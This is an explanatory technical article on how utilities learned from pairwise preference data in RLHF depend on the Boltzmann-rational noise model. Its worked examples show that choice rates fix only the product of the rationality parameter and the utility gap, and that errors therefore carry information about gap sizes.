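# Why utilities learned from preference data depend on the assumed noise model

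## What is a Boltzmann-rational teacher?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. They show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, fit a numerical score to those preferences, and train the model to produce responses that score well.

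People make mistakes when they compare things, and they disagree with one another. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman et al., 2023) cites three influential RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Learning from such data therefore requires a noise model, which is an assumption about how people's underlying values produce fallible choices. The most common noise model is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person usually picks the better option and errs more often when the two options are close in value. The learned utilities depend on the noise model as well as on the choices.

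### One comparison

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which an apple has a utility of 8 and a banana has a utility of 2. The utility U(i) is how good item i is according to the teacher, the person or system whose comparisons serve as training data. An item can be anything a teacher can compare, such as a fruit, a chatbot's response or a robot's whole path across a room. The learner never sees the utilities. It can only ask the teacher which fruit is better, and the teacher usually, but not always, picks the apple.

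A Boltzmann-rational teacher chooses each item with probability proportional to exp(βU). For a menu with any number of items, the probability of choosing item i is

P(i) = exp(βU(i)) / Σⱼ exp(βU(j)),

where the sum runs over every item j on the menu. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, expected utility takes the place of U, as in the version that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give. The name comes from statistical mechanics. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) spells out the match: a physical system at a fixed temperature occupies a state of energy −U with a probability of exactly this form. The rationality parameter β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature, so a "hot" teacher is an erratic one.

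Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* derives the teacher's behavior at the two extremes of β. As β falls to 0, the teacher becomes equally likely to choose any item on the menu. As β grows without limit, the teacher always picks the best item, choosing with equal probability among any that are exactly tied for best.

With only two items the formula becomes simpler. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(8β) gives

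P(apple over banana) = exp(8β) / (exp(8β) + exp(2β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6β)).

Only the utility gap of 6 remains. Writing Δ for the gap between any two items, the general result is P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). This is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that passes through one half when the gap is zero and flattens out towards 0 and 1 on either side. Turned around, it becomes a straight line:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = βΔ.

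The left-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. The same identity appears in economics, for example in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), which calls β the Luce precision parameter.

The table below gives the choice probabilities for several values of β. It also includes a pear worth 7, which is close in value to the apple.

| β | Log-odds, apple against banana | Apple chosen over banana | Apple chosen over pear |
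|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 64.6% | 52.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| 50 | 300 | practically 100% | practically 100% |

A teacher with β = 0.5 wrongly prefers the banana in about one of 21 comparisons, but the pear in more than one of three. Freedman and colleagues consider this link between small utility gaps and frequent errors the model's main virtue and the likely reason it succeeds in practice.

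The model also rules out a consistent bias towards the worse of two items. A Boltzmann-rational teacher errs at random, and for any β above zero, the better item wins more than half the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real people do have such biases. Framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion push human choices in predictable directions, and no value of β can reproduce a teacher who reliably chooses the banana because of how the question was worded. This is a serious limitation, but the model is the standard one, and the difficulties with measuring utility appear even when a teacher fits it perfectly.

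### Where the formula comes from

Why the exponential function, and not some other rule that favours better items? One answer starts from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it as follows. Let A be a menu and B a smaller menu drawn from it. For any item a in B,

P(a from A) = P(a from B) × P(the choice from A falls in B).

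At β = 0.25, a teacher offered all three fruits picks the apple 50.0% of the time, the pear 38.9% and the banana 11.1%, so the teacher picks either the apple or the banana 61.1% of the time. Offered only those two, the teacher picks the apple 81.8% of the time, and 0.611 × 0.818 = 0.500, the probability of picking the apple from all three. Equivalently, the axiom means that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is on the menu. Here the odds of choosing the apple over the banana are about 4.5 to 1 whether or not the pear is available.

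Luce proved that if every item has some chance of winning each pairwise choice, then his choice axiom holds exactly when each item can be assigned a number α such that choice probabilities are proportional to exp(α). He later called the axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". The theorem gives only one number per item, so interpreting α as β times U is a further step, which assumes that utility already has its own scale.

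Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, takes that further step explicitly. He considers an agent choosing among actions whose values already lie on a cardinal scale, meaning one on which the sizes of gaps have meaning. Luce wanted to describe human choice, while Pitis asks how an agent ought to choose. He strengthens Luce's condition, so that the odds of a over b depend only on the gap between their values, through a single function ψ that is the same for every pair. He also assumes that better actions receive higher probability. The first part of his proof is then short. With three options, the odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. The corresponding gaps add up, so

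ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

Exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, which is the Boltzmann formula. As Pitis writes, "No axiomatization determines β."

He notes that the argument needs a third option through which to compare the other two. With only two options, the axiom holds if the odds follow any increasing function of the gap, provided that swapping the options inverts the odds. RLHF usually presents responses two at a time, so the axiom allows other noise curves there, although the logistic is a natural choice.

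Pairwise data can still provide a test. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, explain that Luce's Product Rule plays the same role for pairs as the choice axiom does for larger menus. The product of the probabilities that the apple beats the pear, the pear beats the banana and the banana beats the apple must equal the product for the same cycle in reverse. At β = 0.25, both products are about 0.080. An experimenter with many comparisons of all three pairs can check whether a real teacher's choices satisfy this equality.

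Even where the axiom applies, it has a well-known weakness. Independence from the rest of the menu is a reasonable requirement when items are distinct, but a poor one when some are near-duplicates. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among 11 responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and leaves about 9% for the one response that is different.

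A second derivation starts from errors of perception. Suppose that when choosing, the teacher perceives each item's utility plus a random error and picks the item that looks best. Economists call this a random utility model. The derivation assumes that the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), a paper on using human choices as steps in a sampling algorithm, gives the usual reason for assuming Gumbel errors: they approximate Gaussian ones and make the algebra easier.

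The calculation takes a few lines. Measure everything in units of the noise scale, so that the gap becomes βΔ and the probability that an error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Fix the apple's error at x. The apple then wins if the banana's error is below x + βΔ, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(x + βΔ))). Averaging over all values of x, with the substitution t = exp(−x), gives

P(apple over banana) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−βΔ))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

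With more items on the menu, each extra rival adds its own exponential term inside the bracket, and the full Boltzmann formula comes out.

In this account, β is the inverse of the noise scale. The standard deviation of a Gumbel error is about 1.28/β. For a teacher with β = 0.25, that is 5.1 utility points, nearly as large as the gap of 6 between the two fruits, which is why the teacher chooses the banana 18% of the time.

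Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the same equivalence holds exactly when a language model picks its next word. The model computes a score for every candidate word. Sampling at temperature τ is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise of scale τ to each score and picking the word with the highest total, so β = 1/τ. An analyst can read an open model's scores directly, and whoever runs the model sets the temperature, but nobody can observe either one in a human teacher.

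Even if a teacher's pairwise choices followed the logistic curve perfectly, they would not prove that the underlying errors were Gumbel, because other error distributions give the same choice probabilities for pairs. For choices among three items, however, Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's choice axiom, Thurstone's theory of comparative judgment* that the Gumbel is the only error distribution, within this class of models, that agrees with Luce's axiom.

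### From comparisons to a reward model

Applied to pairs, the Boltzmann formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the basis of the usual way to train a reward model, the function that predicts utilities in RLHF and is normally a neural network. (Utility is called reward once a system trains on it.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on language model responses. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the person prefers the second answer. The record used to fit the reward model contains only the question, the winner and the loser, and omits how much better the winner was.

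Suppose there are n such records, with winner wₖ and loser lₖ in the k-th. Writing σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and assuming that the records are independent, the log-likelihood of the whole set is

L(U) = Σₖ ln σ(β[U(wₖ) − U(lₖ)]).

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the noise model gives to the teacher's choice. Fitting means finding the utilities that maximize L, which are the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu and colleagues omit β from the formula, as is common in RLHF, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

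If a teacher compares the apple and the banana 100 times and picks the apple 82 times, the likelihood is highest when the predicted probability of picking the apple is 0.82. With β = 1, the apple's utility is then higher than the banana's by ln(82/18), or about 1.52. During fitting, each record raises the winner's utility and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the current predicted probability of the opposite result. A result with a predicted probability of 5% therefore has 19 times as much effect as one with a predicted probability of 95%. The utilities stop changing when these adjustments cancel out.

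With many thousands of different responses, estimating a separate reward for each is impractical. In the simplest solution, which Liu and colleagues describe, a language model converts each prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 numbers for Meta's LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Finding the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. Developers often instead take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the entire network to raise L. The trained model can assign rewards to responses that no teacher has compared.

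### Identifiability

Too little data is one of two distinct problems that can keep a learner from recovering the teacher's true utilities from comparisons. At a true choice probability of 81.8%, the learner can estimate the log-odds of 1.5 with a standard error of about 0.26 from 100 comparisons, and 0.026 from 10,000. Freedman and colleagues derive bounds on the number of questions a learner needs, which depend on how often the teacher answers the hardest question correctly. Learning takes more comparisons when teachers are unreliable or items are closely matched, but a learner with enough comparisons can overcome both difficulties.

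Collecting more comparisons does not solve the other problem. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. It is not identifiable if two different values of it predict exactly the same choice frequencies, because then no observation could favour one over the other. Suppose the apple is worth 108 and the banana 102. The gap is still 6, so every probability in the table stays the same, and no number of comparisons would distinguish this teacher from the original one.

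The learned utilities also depend on which comparisons the learner collects. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that utilities are comparable only among items connected by a chain of choices. If teachers compare fruits only with fruits and bicycles only with bicycles, no number of answers will determine whether an apple has higher utility than a bicycle.

In the best possible case, one Boltzmann-rational teacher answers every possible comparison as many times as the learner likes. The learner then has the exact choice probability, and therefore the log-odds, for every pair. But β and the utility gap enter those log-odds only as a product, so the learner can't determine the size of the gaps in U unless β is known.

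## Why can comparisons not separate utility from rationality?

A teacher who picks the apple over the banana 95.3% of the time might have a strong preference and answer carelessly, or have a weak preference and answer carefully. The choice rate can't distinguish these cases because it determines only βΔ, the product of the teacher's rationality β and the utility difference Δ. The same ambiguity arises with any number of items, and a short theorem shows exactly which combinations of utilities and rationality remain possible.

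### The theorem

Let (U, β) and (U′, β′) be two descriptions of a teacher, each consisting of a utility for every item and a positive rationality parameter. They give the same choice probability for every pair of items if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every item i,

U′(i) = (β/β′) U(i) + c.

For the "if" direction, subtracting the equation for item j from the equation for item i cancels the constant and leaves U′(i) − U′(j) = (β/β′)[U(i) − U(j)]. Multiplying both sides by β′ shows that the two descriptions give the same log-odds, and therefore the same choice probability.

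For the "only if" direction, suppose that the two descriptions agree on every choice probability. The logistic curve always rises, so two different log-odds never give the same probability. Hence β′[U′(i) − U′(j)] = β[U(i) − U(j)] for every pair. Now pick any item r as a reference, set j = r and solve for U′(i):

U′(i) = (β/β′) U(i) + [U′(r) − (β/β′) U(r)].

Nothing in the square bracket depends on i, so the bracket is the constant c, which completes the proof.

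The table below gives three descriptions of one teacher's taste in fruit.

| β | Apple | Pear | Banana | Gap between apple and banana | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |

In all three rows, the teacher picks the apple over the banana 95.3% of the time, the pear over the banana 92.4% of the time, and the apple over the pear 62.2% of the time. The utility gap in the first row is 20 times the gap in the last, but no comparison of these fruits could show which row is right.

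Choice rates near one half are also ambiguous in a way that the Boltzmann model does not represent. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from inner conflict. A person may have no reason to prefer either option, as when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or may have strong reasons on both sides, as when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers. If people answer almost at random in both cases, a fitted Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs a product βΔ close to zero, even though far more is at stake in the second.

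### Why more data does not help

More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the product of β and the utility gap, but the gap could still be 6, 3, 0.3 or any other positive number, with a different β for each.

Comparing more items doesn't help, because each new item adds one unknown utility and only one independent log-odds value. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but only n − 1 of their log-odds are independent, because the log-odds for any pair follow from the log-odds of each item against a common reference. The n utilities and β make n + 1 unknowns. Ten items, for example, give 45 pairs, 9 independent log-odds and 11 unknowns. The additive constant and the scale therefore always remain undetermined. The extra pairs can be used to detect a teacher who isn't Boltzmann-rational, since such a teacher may violate Luce's Product Rule, but they can't determine the scale.

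Larger menus fail for a similar reason. By Luce's axiom, the odds between two items are the same on every menu, so a larger menum gives only the same pairwise odds. Complete rankings don't help either, because the Plackett–Luce model, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of menu choices, first the best of all the items, then the best of the rest, and so on. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models on preference strength, notes that Plackett–Luce utilities are identifiable up to an additive shift, under conditions similar to those for Bradley–Terry. That result assumes β = 1. If β is free, the scale of the utilities is also undetermined.

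For an agent that values having a choice, Pitis also derives the value of a whole menu as (1/β) ln Σⱼ exp(βU(j)). Halving every utility and doubling β halves the value of every menu and leaves their ranking unchanged, so an observer who knew how the agent ranked all possible menus would still not know the scale of its utilities.

If several teachers share the same utilities, their choices determine the ratios between their rationality parameters (β) but not their individual values. Freedman and colleagues estimate each teacher's β from the log-odds of their choices on a single pair, up to a factor that depends on the unknown utility gap. Using the same pair for every teacher puts all the estimates on the same scale. In 100 simulations with two teachers whose β values were 0.01 and 1, they rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1, and the mean squared error was 0.061. Because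 the rescaling supplied the correct value of the larger parameter, this error measures only how well the method recovers the ratio.

### The likelihood ridge

The theorem can be shown on a graph of the likelihood when a learner estimates β and the gap Δ between the apple and the banana together. If the teacher picked the apple 95.3% of the time, the likelihood of the recorded choices is highest wherever βΔ = 3. With Δ on one axis and β on the other, these points form a curve through (6, 0.5), (3, 1) and (0.3, 10), and the likelihood is exactly the same all along it. More comparisons make the likelihood fall more steeply on either side of the curve, but they don't make any point on the curve more likely than another.

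Statisticians calculate standard errors from a matrix that measures how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak. Here, apart from a common factor, the matrix has rows (Δ², βΔ) and (βΔ, β²). Its determinant is Δ²β² − (βΔ)² = 0, so neither β nor Δ has a finite standard error when both are estimated.

Software that fits both parameters will still return an answer, but the answer depends on where the search starts. If the program climbs the log-likelihood in very small steps, β² − Δ² stays constant, because the log-likelihood's slope in the β direction is Δ times some factor and its slope in the Δ direction is β times the same factor. A search that starts at β = 1 and Δ = 0 ends at β ≈ 1.88 and Δ ≈ 1.59, while one that starts at β = 5 and Δ = 0 ends at β ≈ 5.04 and Δ ≈ 0.60. Both results predict the observed choice rate perfectly. Adding a penalty on large utilities doesn't determine β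 and Δ either, because with β free, the program can always reduce the penalty by shrinking the utilities and raising β.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of β and the utilities, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The likelihood is constant along the ridge, so the relative probabilities of points on it never change. If the learner considers only the three teachers in the table above and gives them prior probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, those probabilities will be the same after a million comparisons.

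With a continuous prior, the result is easier to mistake for a measurement of β. Suppose the learner's priors for the logarithm of β and the logarithm of the gap are independent bell curves, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Unlimited data then fix the product of β and the gap at 3. The learner's median estimate of β rises from 1 to 1.73, and its 95% range narrows to between about 0.43 and 6.9. These changes occur because the learner divides the known product between two unknowns according to its prior. If it had started out more confident about β, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm, the same data would have given medians of 1.25 for β and 2.41 for the gap, instead of 1.73 for each.

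### What comparisons determine

How much a learner can recover about the utilities depends on what is already known about β. The table below assumes unlimited data and a chain of comparisons that connects all the items. The true utilities of the apple, pear and banana are 8, 7 and 2.

| What the learner knows about β | What the comparisons determine | Other utilities that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|
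| Its exact value | Every utility gap, and therefore the utilities up to an additive constant | 108, 107 and 102 |
| Only that it is positive | The order of the items and the ratios between gaps, and therefore the utilities up to a positive affine transformation | 4, 3.5 and 1 |
| Nothing, not even its sign | The ratios between gaps, but not the order of the items | −8, −7 and −2 |

A positive affine transformation multiplies every utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each. In the second case, the learner still knows that the apple is the best fruit and that its lead over the banana is 1.2 times the pear's lead. It can also choose between gambles. A coin toss between the apple and the banana has an expected utility of 5, which is less than the pear's 7. Halving all the utilities changes these values to 2.5 and 3.5, so the pear is still the better choice. A learner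 that only has to choose the option with the highest expected utility therefore doesn't need β. The scale matters when the learner has to weigh utilities against something in a different unit, such as the fee for asking the teacher another question or the penalty term in RLHF.

### When the sign of β is unknown

A teacher with a negative β picks the worse item more often than the better one. Flipping the signs of β and every utility leaves their products unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. A teacher with utilities of 8, 7 and 2 and a β of 0.5 therefore chooses with the same probabilities as one with utilities of −8, −7 and −2 and a β of −0.5. The second teacher likes the banana best, with a utility of −2, but usually picks the other item.

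*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner can be any rule that turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Boltzmann choice with a particular β is one example. An observer who knows the person's behavior completely looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) equals that behavior.

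Armstrong and Mindermann then define a negated planner −p, which responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying the negated planner to the negated reward gives

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

If one pair fits the behavior, the other fits equally well. Limiting the range of the rewards doesn't help, because all rewards in the paper lie between −1 and 1, and negation keeps them there. The authors see no problem with shifting or rescaling a reward function, since this doesn't change the order of preferences. But negation reverses the order, so a system that confidently maximized −R would do as badly as possible by the person's own standards.

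Preferring the simpler explanation may not help the observer find the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs takes little code, so the true pair and its negation are almost equally simple. Some absurd explanations may be simpler than either. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed behavior. Another combines a planner that always maximizes immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which makes the person perfectly rational by definition.

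The authors argue that the true explanation needs a longer program because it has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture with qualitative support. The simplicity argument also requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest code. The negated pair reproduces the behavior in any language.

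Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or rationality, which observation alone can't justify. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the impossibility results concern learners that infer the reward function and the model of behavior together from a single stream of data. Preference learning avoids the worst of the problem by assuming Boltzmann choice with a positive β. A positive sign is easy to defend for annotators who are trying to do their job, but the justification comes from what developers know about annotators, not from the choice frequencies. If someone accidentally swapped the columns for preferred and rejected responses, the data would look just as orderly.

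### Constants that differ between prompts

In RLHF, a teacher normally compares two responses to the same prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write the reward as r(x, y), for a response y in a context x. Because both responses in a comparison share a context, the undetermined additive constant can differ for each x, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 constants undetermined. If a reward model assigns 3 to a correct answer about the president of South Africa and 5 to a poem about autumn, the comparisons provide no evidence that the poem is the better response.

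A neural network will still produce both numbers, because developers fit a single function to all the prompts instead of a separate utility for each item. In the simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of features, any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses and cancels out, so the comparisons don't constrain its weight. The relative level of rewards for different prompts then depends on how the developers initialized the model and on any penalty they placed on its weights.

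If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of items, such as the fruits and the bicycles, each group also has its own constant. The groups still share a scale if the same β applies to both. The learner could then discover that the utility gap between the apple and the banana is twice the gap between two bicycles, without knowing which group is better.

With finite data, the comparison graph must be strongly connected, a classical condition that *ResponseRank* cites. This means that a chain of recorded wins, not just of comparisons, must lead from any item to any other. If the apple has won all its comparisons, no chain of wins leads to it. Raising its utility then always raises the likelihood, so the estimate grows without bound.

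### Fixing one quantity or both

Since the data determine only the product, the learner has to choose a unit. It can set β to 1, which *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes as a common assumption in other work. A utility gap of 1 then means log-odds of 1, or a choice rate of 73.1%, and the three fruits have utilities of 3, 2.5 and 0. The learner can instead fix the range, for example by giving the best item a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The fruits then have utilities of 1, 0.83 and 0, and the learner estimates β as 3. Neither choice can be wrong, because each only sets the unit in which utility is measured.

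A learner cannot fix both β and the range arbitrarily, because their product equals the log-odds of choosing the best item over the worst, which the data determine. A learner that assumes that β is 1 and that the fruits' utilities range from 0 to 10 predicts that the teacher will choose the banana over the apple only once in about 22,000 comparisons. The actual rate is about one in 21, so at least one of the two assumptions must be false.

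A learner that makes both assumptions can lose information in the data. If it sets β to 1 and restricts utilities to the range from 0 to 1, the highest choice rate it can represent is 73.1%, but the teacher chooses the apple over the banana 95.3% of the time and the pear over the banana 92.4% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best available fit puts the banana at 0 and both the apple and the pear at 1, even though the teacher chooses the apple over the pear 62.2% of the time. With either assumption alone, the learner would have recovered the order of all three fruits and the ratios between the gaps in their utilities.

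This double assumption is easy to make by accident. One of Freedman and colleagues' algorithms takes the teacher's β and the minimum and maximum utilities as inputs, and they prove that it converges to the true utilities. The result holds if those inputs are correct, but anyone who applies the algorithm to real teachers needs evidence for them. Setting β to 1 can also be a factual claim by itself if the utilities already have a unit. If utility is measured in dollars, β = 1 implies that a teacher choosing between two items whose values differ by one dollar will pick the more valuable item 73.1% of the time.

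### Choices that unfold over time

A robot crossing a room makes a series of choices, each of which affects its later options. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what can be inferred about a reward function from such behavior when β is known and data are unlimited. The reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

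One source of data is the robot's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage: the expected return from taking that action and then behaving optimally, minus the expected return from behaving optimally from the start. Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change.

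The first, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. When the discounted rewards are summed over a whole trajectory, the term added at each step cancels the term subtracted at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The value of every action available in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so each action's advantage stays the same.

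The second change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while preserving the average. If an action takes the robot to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 lead to the same policy as rewards of 100 and −96. Neither kind of change affects which policies are optimal, so a learner can use any of these reward functions in the same environment, but the differences can matter in a new one. If someone locks the door to the hall and the action now always leads to the kitchen, its true reward is 4, but the learned reward may be 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the outcomes change, the learned reward for an action can be any number. The result assumes that rewards depend on where a step leads.

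Comparisons of trajectories determine more. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational teacher compares fragments of any length by their returns, down to single steps and the empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing a single step with it reveals β times the reward for that step. If β is known, these comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur, including the additive constant. If the teacher compares only complete trajectories from possible starting states, the comparisons leave potential shaping undetermined when Φ is the same at every starting state, because such shaping shifts all returns by the same amount, like the constant c in the theorem. They also don't determine the reward for steps that the robot can never reach.

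If β is unknown, the scale becomes undetermined in these cases too. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies all returns and advantages by that number, and dividing β by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Comparisons of complete trajectories then determine returns up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences between lotteries over those trajectories would determine returns to exactly the same extent. A learner with unlimited comparisons from a Boltzmann-rational teacher can therefore predict how that teacher would rank all such lotteries without knowing β.

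## How do a teacher's mistakes reveal the size of a utility gap?

The apple is 6 points better than the banana and 1 point better than the pear. A teacher who never makes mistakes always picks the apple over either fruit, so the learner finds out only that the apple is best. A teacher with β = 0.25 picks the apple over the banana 81.8% of the time and over the pear 56.2% of the time. From these mistakes, the learner can tell that the pear is much closer in value to the apple than the banana is. If the learner also knows β, it can calculate both gaps.

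### From error rates to utility gaps

The log-odds of a Boltzmann-rational teacher's choice equal βΔ, so dividing them by β gives the gap:

Δ = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

Freedman and colleagues use this formula in their simplest algorithm, with the observed choice rate in place of P. For the teacher above, a rate of 81.8% has log-odds of 1.5, so the utility gap is 1.5/0.25 = 6. A rate of 56.2% has log-odds of 0.25, which gives a gap of 1.

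If the learner assumes the wrong β, its estimates of the gaps are all wrong by the same factor. When it assumes a value b and the true value is β, it estimates a gap of Δ as (β/b)Δ. If it assumes that this teacher's β is 0.5, it estimates the gaps as 3 and 0.5, half their true size. If it assumes a value 10% too low, its estimates are all about 11% too large.

Sampling error in the choice rate P shrinks with more data, unlike an error in β, but its effect on the estimated gap depends on how often the teacher errs. A small change ε in P changes the estimated gap by about ε/(βP(1 − P)), which grows very large as P approaches 1. Suppose a teacher with β = 1 answers the same question 1,000 times. An increase from 400 mistakes to 401 lowers the estimated gap by about 0.004, while an increase from one mistake to two lowers it by about 0.69.

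### A decision that depends on size

The order of the items is enough for a learner that can pick the best one directly, but may not be when each option is a mixture of items. Freedman and colleagues study such choices in what they call a hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or "arms", and sees how much the chosen one pays. In the hidden version, the agent sees which item it receives but not how much the item is worth. At each step it can either pull an arm or ask one of several teachers to compare two items.

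The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. Application papers have a relevance of 8 to the student's research, Benchmark papers 5 and Theory papers 1. At the ICLR conference, 80% of papers are Application and 20% are Theory. At ICML, 20% are Application and 80% are Benchmark. These numbers are arbitrary. The system isn't given the relevance scores and has to learn them from professors' comparisons of types of paper. The table gives the expected relevance of a random paper from each conference, first with the true scores and then with a lower score for Application papers.

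| Relevance of an Application paper | ICLR | ICML | Better conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6 | ICLR |
| 6 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0 | 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 | ICML |

In both rows, Application papers are the most relevant and Theory papers the least. A professor who never made mistakes would give the same answers in both cases, so the system could not determine which conference to recommend.

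Subtracting one conference's expected relevance from the other's shows exactly what the system needs to know. With A, B and T for the three types of paper, ICLR's advantage is

0.6 [U(A) − U(B)] − 0.2 [U(B) − U(T)].

ICLR is therefore better whenever the gap between Application and Benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between Benchmark and Theory papers. The true ratio of these gaps is three quarters, but it would be one quarter if Application papers were worth 6. A single fallible professor's choices reveal this ratio even if nobody knows the professor's β. If one professor compares Application with Benchmark papers and another compares Benchmark with Theory papers, inferring the ratio also requires knowing the ratio of their β values.

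If professors charge a fee for each answer, the system also needs β itself to judge whether a gain of 1.0 point of relevance per paper is worth a 2-point fee. When Freedman and colleagues raised the fees, their main algorithm asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference.

### How informative is one comparison?

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information, which is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood. Let y be 1 if the better item wins a comparison and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the answer is y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P). Since P changes with the gap at a rate of βP(1 − P), the slope with respect to Δ simplifies to β(y − P). The variance of y is P(1 − P), so the information about Δ from one comparison is

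I(Δ) = β²P(1 − P).

After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI).

Raising β increases the factor β², because a given change in the gap produces a larger change in the log-odds, but it reduces the factor P(1 − P), because the teacher makes fewer mistakes. For a fixed gap Δ, if we write x = βΔ, the information becomes x²P(1 − P)/Δ². This is largest when (x/2) tanh(x/2) = 1, which gives x ≈ 2.4. The better item then wins about 92% of the time, so the ideal teacher for measuring a gap is wrong in about one comparison out of 12.

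The table applies the formula to a gap of 3, the true difference between Application and Benchmark papers.

| β | How often the better item wins | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 410 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 91.7% | 20 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 22 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 100 |
| 4 | 99.999% | 10,000 |
| 50 | practically 100% | 6 × 10⁶¹ |

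The number of comparisons needed changes little for β between about 0.5 and 1, but rises quickly outside that range. Even with the ideal teacher, whose β is optimal, each comparison provides only about 0.44/Δ² of information, so a standard error equal to 10% of the gap takes about 230 comparisons, however large the gap is.

The figure of 20 comparisons is only a guide, because the standard-error formula is an approximation for large samples. A teacher with β = 0.8 has an 18% chance of getting all 20 right, and the learner could then conclude only that the gap is probably larger than some minimum.

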